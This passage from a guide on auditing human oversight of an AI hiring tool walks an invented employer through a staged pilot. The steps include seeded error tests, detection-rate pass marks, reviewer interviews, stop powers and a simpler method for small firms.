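If the invented employer wrote "independently audited" on its careers page after a New York-style bias audit, applicants would probably assume that someone had checked the tool for mistakes. It would be more honest to say that an auditor had compared the tool's scores for men and women and for different ethnic groups, and that nobody had yet tested whether recruiters catch its errors.

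## Running a pilot audit in stages

In a staged pilot audit, an auditor examines a limited deployment step by step, and the deployer must pass each stage before widening use. Neither the AI Act nor UK data protection law prescribes such an audit of human oversight, and nor does the guidance from the ICO, the Dutch data protection authority or the Australian Government. Buscemi and colleagues note that ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, sets requirements for an organisation's processes but does not specify how to verify compliance with the Act. The European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists guidelines on deployers' obligations among the Commission's plans for 2026. Banks and hospitals should also check their own sector's rules, which may require other tests.

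Deployers therefore have to assemble a procedure from ordinary audit practice. *Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) describes research by Ojewale and colleagues, who interviewed experts, reviewed 435 audit tools and sorted the tools into seven stages, from discovering harms to pressing for change. *A Guide to ICO Audit*, which covers the ICO's audits of AI, is closer to what an employer needs. The ICO's auditors agree a scope, read documents, interview staff, test controls and write a report. Human review is one of 13 areas they may cover, but the guide does not mention measuring how many errors reviewers catch, so the employer has to add that test.

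| Stage | Evidence | Who is responsible | How the deployer can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Agree scope, criteria and consequences | A signed plan | A named executive | Nobody will commit to a pass mark, or to stopping |
| 2. Check documents | Instructions, rota, permissions, decision records | The system owner supplies them; the auditor checks | Nobody on duty could have stopped the tool |
| 3. Watch and interview reviewers | Timed reviews, private interviews | The auditor | Reviewers lack time or fear overruling the tool |
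| 4. Test with seeded cases | Detection and false-alarm rates | The auditor, with someone outside recruitment | The results miss the agreed marks |
| 5. Widen, repair or stop | A signed decision with reasons | The executive | The executive widens use despite a failure |
| 6. Return and publish | New results and a public summary | The auditor and the executive | Results have fallen, or repairs have lapsed |

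### Agreeing the plan

The New Zealand Ministry for Regulation's *AI Guidance Grow as you learn* advises regulators that use AI to start where outputs are easy to check and errors are unlikely to do harm. Recruitment offers few such starting points, because a wrong rejection harms the applicant even in a pilot. The invented employer can at least limit how many applicants face this risk. The figures for its pilot are also invented.

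The employer sends one application in ten through the redesigned process for three months, 1,800 in total. About 900 of these get red scores, and about 45 of those scores are wrong. The employer picks the applications at random from both offices and all vacancies, because it would learn little about accountants in Rotterdam from a pilot confined to warehouse jobs in Leeds.

The pilot protects people only if the employer switches the tool off for the other 90 per cent of applications and has people read them. If recruiters went on clicking through red scores for those applications, they would wrongly reject 135 suitable people a month while the auditor studied the other 15. Switching to human readers is expensive, which is a good reason to run a pilot before using a tool on everybody.

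Reading the pilot's red and amber applications takes about 90 hours a month, and the seeded cases add another eight. The employer shares the work among four reviewers because, although one could do it all, the audit would then test only that person.

The ICO records the agreed scope in a letter of engagement before its auditors start. The employer's plan should also state what result leads to what decision. Langer, Lazar and Baum warn that, without concrete standards, an organisation can justify almost any oversight arrangement in hindsight as the best possible one. The employer sets three criteria:

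- The lower limit of the 95 per cent interval for the detection rate must be at least 60 per cent.
- Reviewers may wrongly change no more than 5 per cent of the right red scores. Without this limit, a team could pass by reversing everything.
- The manager on duty must be able to stop the tool without asking anyone.

With 60 seeded errors, the first criterion gives three possible outcomes.

| Errors caught, out of 60 | What the interval shows | Decision |
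|---|---|---|
| 44 or more | The detection rate is plausibly no lower than 60% | Widen, if the other criteria are met |
| 29 to 43 | It could be above or below 60% | Repair, then test once more |
| 28 or fewer | It is plausibly below 60% even at best | Stop |

The plan allows only one repeat test, which must follow a repair and use new seeds. A team with a true detection rate of 70 per cent would pass about one test in three. If the employer could keep retesting that team without changing anything, the team would have about a 70 per cent chance of passing at least once in three attempts.

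The audit should end if the executive will not sign a plan that keeps the tool at 10 per cent after a failure. Otherwise, the employer would be paying for results it had not agreed to act on.

### Checking the documents

ICO auditors ask for policies, impact assessments, training modules and technical documents before they visit. To audit oversight, they would also need the rota, the software permissions and the records of individual decisions.

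Gaube and colleagues provide a template for organising this material. It covers the task, the AI system and the people involved, then who monitors the system, who decides to intervene and how. When the researchers tried it on a hiring system, they found two formally designated overseers who might each leave a problem to the other. The invented employer could have the same trouble if managers in Leeds and Rotterdam could both stop the tool but each assumed the other was watching the combined figures.

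The auditor should also follow several applications from arrival to decision, because oversight depends partly on which outputs reach the reviewers, as *Beyond accuracy* (2026) points out. If a setting sent applications written in Dutch straight to rejection, even an excellent reviewer could not correct those rejections.

As Janssen argues, a plain log will not show who could have intervened. The auditor therefore picks a date and time, asks who could have stopped the tool then, and has that person log in and pause it on a test vacancy. If that person is the deputy and their password does not work, the employer fails this stage until it does.

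Nobody can study all 900 red decisions closely, so the auditor has to choose some. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), which deals with audits inside AI developers, suggests choosing cases at random, by signs of risk, or both. It also considers how many checks an auditor needs to find at least one failure. If a share *f* of the records has a fault, the chance of finding one among *n* random records is:

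1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

To have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one faulty record, the auditor must read 14 random records if 20 per cent are faulty, 59 if 5 per cent are, and 299 if only 1 per cent are. Rare faults are easier to find by checking the records most likely to contain them. In the hypothetical pilot, the auditor reads 60 random records and another 20 that look suspicious, such as the fastest decisions and those where a reviewer kept pasting the same reason.

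### Watching and asking

*The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for arrangements in which a reviewer appears to be in control but cannot in practice judge independently. It recommends testing whether reviewers have the necessary expertise, time, evidence, authority and protection. An auditor could do this as follows:

- **Expertise:** the reviewer assesses two applications without a score and explains the result.
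- **Time:** the auditor times complete reviews and compares them with the daily caseload.
- **Evidence:** the reviewer finds the original CV and the requirement that the tool marked as missing.
- **Authority:** the reviewer reverses a score on a test application, and the auditor checks that no rejection goes out.
- **Protection:** the auditor asks, in private, what happened the last time someone overruled the tool.

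The last item needs privacy because the written policy may be misleading. Advisers in Poland's job centres were allowed to change the algorithm's categories, but the Dutch Data Protection Authority cites research in which an adviser recalled a trainer warning staff not to, "because the Ministry will check it". An auditor who read only the rules would have concluded that advisers were free to disagree with the algorithm.

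In its consultation draft, the Dutch authority also advises testing an algorithm with its reviewers before deployment, to learn how long they need, what they don't know and which factors the algorithm leaves out. The authority published the guidance in July 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*.

In the invented pilot, the auditor watches for two days. Reviews take 12 minutes on average, the reviewers know how to reverse a score, and nobody reports pressure to agree with the tool. The employer passes this stage.

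### The test, the repair and the second test

Over the three months, someone outside recruitment adds 60 seeded cases with wrong red scores and 60 with correct ones. The reviewers catch 42 of the 60 errors, or 70 per cent, with an interval of 57 to 80 per cent. They fail because the lower end of the interval is below the mark, and they would have needed to catch two more errors to pass.

Under this rule, a team with a true detection rate of 80 per cent would pass more than nine times in ten, and a team at 60 per cent about once in 50. The rule is hardest on teams in between. A more lenient rule would pass more weak teams, and the errors those teams missed would harm applicants.

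False alarms are too rare to be the problem. A second reader checks every score the reviewers changed and finds that they wrongly reversed 17 of about 855 correct scores, or 2 per cent.

The auditor and the reviewers then go through the 18 missed errors. Gaube and colleagues distinguish between having the right information, noticing it, interpreting it correctly and being able to act on it. The remedy depends on which of these went wrong. In 11 cases, the reviewer had not opened the page with the relevant job or certificate. In five, the reviewer read the right lines but did not see that they met the requirement. In the other two, the reviewer noted a doubt but upheld the score.

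Lack of time helps to explain the unopened pages. Reviews took 12 minutes while the auditor was watching but averaged eight in the logs for the whole three months, because a manager kept giving the reviewers other urgent work.

The employer takes that work away, trains the reviewers on old applications whose strengths the tool had missed, and reminds them in writing that they may reverse a score whenever they doubt it. It then runs a fresh test for three months, still on 10 per cent of applications. The reviewers catch 51 of 60 new errors. The interval runs from 74 to 92 per cent, so they pass. They also wrongly change 26 correct scores, or 3 per cent, which is within the limit.

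The employer cannot tell whether the extra time or the training helped more, because it changed both at once. It also cannot be sure that the improvement was large, because allowing for chance, the true difference between the two tests could be anything from almost nothing to 29 percentage points. But the plan required only that the second result meet the mark, and it did.

### Widening, repairing or stopping

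If real errors resemble the seeded ones, a detection rate of 74 to 92 per cent would mean that reviewers correct 111 to 138 of the 150 wrong red scores each month once the tool covers all applications. The other 12 to 39 suitable applicants would still be rejected. The executive should see these numbers before signing, because they apply even if the pilot passes.

Going straight from 10 per cent to all applications would also be a mistake, because full use needs eight reviewers and the audit tested only four. The employer could extend the tool to half of the applications while the new reviewers start work, keep adding seeds, and go further only if the larger team also meets the mark.

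The ICO suggests preparing a fallback in case reviewers find a serious fault, and agreeing how long to use it while developers fix the system. At the invented employer, the fallback was for people to read the pilot's applications without the tool. If the repair had taken longer than the agreed time, say two months, the executive would have had to stop the pilot.

From December 2027, a failed test might also trigger the deployer's duty under Article 26 of the AI Act to suspend use of a risky system. The employer should ask its lawyers about this when it writes the plan, before it has any results.

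### Reporting, returning and publishing

ICO auditors typically send a draft report 10 to 15 working days after the audit, with a rating for each area. In the ICO's audit report template, each recommendation has a priority based on the risk. The organisation must accept, partly accept or reject each recommendation. For those it accepts, it must state how and when they will be carried out, and who will do it. An employer can copy this arrangement without changes.

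The auditor returns to the invented employer six months after the second test and runs a third with new seeds. The auditor also checks that the reviewers still have their 12 minutes, since managers are likely to take back time they gave up reluctantly.

The ICO publishes an executive summary of its audits but not the detailed findings. The employer should publish at least the number of planted errors, how many the reviewers caught in each test, the pass mark and the changes it made. Telling applicants that reviewers caught 51 of 60 planted errors would be more informative than promising human oversight, but publishing only that result would hide the reviewers' earlier failure.

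### Where a pass mark comes from

No law sets a minimum detection rate. A single minimum for all uses would be hard to defend, because a missed error matters more in cancer screening than in shortlisting for a summer job. The ICO leaves organisations to choose their own accuracy targets, and the Australian Government advises setting acceptance criteria that reflect a system's use, context and risks.

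The employer therefore has to justify its 60 per cent mark, and could begin by working out how many people would be wrongly rejected at that level. At full use, a true rate of exactly 60 per cent would leave 60 suitable applicants wrongly rejected each month. If an executive would be embarrassed to defend that number of wrong rejections in public, the mark is too low.

A comparison with unaided recruiters is more demanding. The employer could give the 60 seeded applications to experienced recruiters without showing them the tool's colour ratings. If these recruiters put forward 80 per cent of the applications, applicants like these would be better off without the tool than with reviewers who use it and only just passed. The employer would then need a higher pass mark, or strong evidence that the tool helps other applicants enough to outweigh this harm.

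Raising the mark to a lower limit of 80 per cent would require 55 correct answers out of 60, and the reviewers in the example would have failed twice. The employer could narrow the interval by adding more seeds, but this would make the test longer and less realistic.

On these arguments, 60 per cent is defensible for a pilot with 15 wrong scores a month but rather low for permanent use. The employer could raise it to 70 per cent before extending the tool to everyone, and the second result would still pass. Whatever mark it chooses, it should record the reasons and the date, and let people outside the project comment. Staff representatives and former applicants may judge the harm of a wrongful rejection differently from the managers who bought the tool.

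### Choosing the auditor

| | Independence | Access | Cost to the employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal auditors | Depends on whom they report to | Best, and they can stay for months | Staff time |
| Paid outside auditors | Greater, but the employer chooses and pays them | Whatever the contract allows | Fees and staff time |
| A regulator | Greatest | Legal powers, but a short visit | No fee for an ICO audit, though it may lead to enforcement |

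The Australian guidance allows internal or external reviewers, as long as they are independent. An internal auditor who reports to the board may be independent and is well placed to run a three-month test, but one who reports to the system owner is not independent. The ICO asks in its audit toolkit whether an organisation has considered a programme of external audit.

An outside auditor is more detached and may have experience of similar tests, but an employer can make an outsider useless by limiting what they see. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* cites research suggesting that auditors may need to do more than feed a system inputs and look at its outputs. The contract should therefore give the auditor the logs, private interviews and control over the seeds.

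The ICO audits free of charge, usually with the organisation's consent, though it can compel an audit. Organisations may volunteer, but the ICO gives priority to the riskiest ones, so an employer cannot count on being chosen. The ICO acknowledges that an inspection of three to five days "cannot be deemed to be conclusive". That is enough time to check the employer's seeded test, but not to run one.

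Whoever audits, each test in the invented pilot takes roughly 140 hours of staff time: 60 to write 120 seeded cases, 48 for two experienced recruiters to agree on the right answers, 24 for the reviewers to read the cases, and about ten for second readings of changed scores. This employer would probably get the best value by having an internal auditor who reports to the board run the test, and an outside auditor spend a few days checking the method, the seeds and the missed errors.

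### Making the findings count

In 2020, England's exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40 per cent of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. According to the EDPS, Ofqual had an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change how the regulator used the algorithm. The Royal Statistical Society offered to help with a review but faced non-disclosure agreements and limited engagement, and nothing obliged Ofqual to act on any expert advice it received.

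An employer can avoid this by deciding before the audit who must respond to the findings. *Beyond accuracy* recommends recording who justifies the assessment of a system, who can scrutinise it and what triggers action. It adds that a public body may be both provider and deployer, and would then be justifying and scrutinising its own work. The invented employer splits the roles. The system owner justifies the tool, the auditor scrutinises it, and a named executive with no savings target tied to the tool decides how to respond.

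The auditor sends the findings to the executive and the system owner on the same day, so that neither can soften them for the other. If the executive does not reply within ten working days, the auditor takes the findings to the board.

*Can AI be Accountable?* argues that accountability must include sanctions. A private employer that audits itself faces none unless it creates them. The simplest sanction is to let permission to use the software expire. The executive authorises the pilot until a fixed date, after which the provider's software stops scoring applications unless the executive has signed a new authorisation and attached the test results. If the employer delays, it loses the use of the software, whereas under an open-ended permission a manager who disliked the results could delay while the software kept running.

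Somebody must also be able to halt the tool between tests. During the pilot, the auditor and the manager on duty should both have this power, and the auditor should use it once as a drill. If the drill fails because recruitment cannot run for a day without the tool, the employer cannot yet halt it in practice.

### What can make a good result misleading

Staff may work more carefully when they know they are being watched, as the invented reviewers did during the auditor's two days. Hidden seeds spread over three months reduce this effect, but the reviewers still know that a test is under way. The Dutch authority warns that monitoring can also make reviewers less willing to question the tool, so an auditor should look for a drop in overrides as well as a rise.

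The pilot's small size makes the test easier than ordinary work. With 60 seeded errors among about 1,000 red applications, reviewers see wrong scores twice as often as they normally would. The reviewers may also be the employer's most motivated staff, and a three-month pilot may miss the rush of graduate applications. The employer can choose reviewers at random and keep seeding errors through a busy season, but part of the problem will remain until the tool is in full use.

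Audit results also go out of date. Janssen, writing about AI agents, argues that an audit at a single point in time poorly suits a system that keeps producing new behaviour. Even for a simpler scoring tool, the employer should decide in advance which changes require a new test: an update that changes scores or the screen, a new type of vacancy, a change in which applications reach reviewers, or the replacement of a quarter of the team. The employer may otherwise learn of an update from rejected applicants, so the contract should require the provider to announce updates beforehand.

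A full audit after every update would be too much work. The employer could instead order a full test only if reviewers caught fewer than 14 of the first 20 seeded errors after an update. If their true detection rate was still 85 per cent, this rule would trigger an unnecessary test about once in 50 updates. If the rate had fallen to 50 per cent, the rule would trigger a test more than nine times in ten. For a fall to 70 per cent, it would do so only about four times in ten, so it can't replace the regular audit.

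### A lighter version for small organisations

Langer, Lazar and Baum note that uncertainty about compliance burdens small businesses most, because they cannot afford a compliance department. Another invented example is a small firm with one recruiter and a tool that gives 40 red scores a month.

The firm should begin by listing the AI systems it uses. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* reports that people asked to name them usually mention three or four at first, and then someone in human resources remembers a screening tool in pilot. The article also warns against relying on the vendor's documents, which may describe the product well but cannot show what happened within the firm.

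Seeding errors works poorly at this scale. With 20 seeded errors, the recruiter would have to catch 17 to reach a lower limit of 60 per cent on the catch rate, and 20 extra CVs would stand out among so few real ones. Instead, a second person can re-read every rejected application before the email goes out, without seeing the colour or the first decision. At 12 minutes each, this takes eight hours a month, and any errors the second reader finds are real ones that the firm can still correct.

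Before starting, the owner writes one page naming the second reader, the number of missed errors in three months that would end the trial, and the date the trial ends unless the owner renews it. If nobody in the firm is independent of the recruiter, it and another small firm could read each other's rejections, provided they remove names and tell applicants about the arrangement.

The second reading takes eight hours, in addition to the eight the recruiter needs to read the same 40 applications properly. A firm that finds this too much should consider whether it needs the tool.
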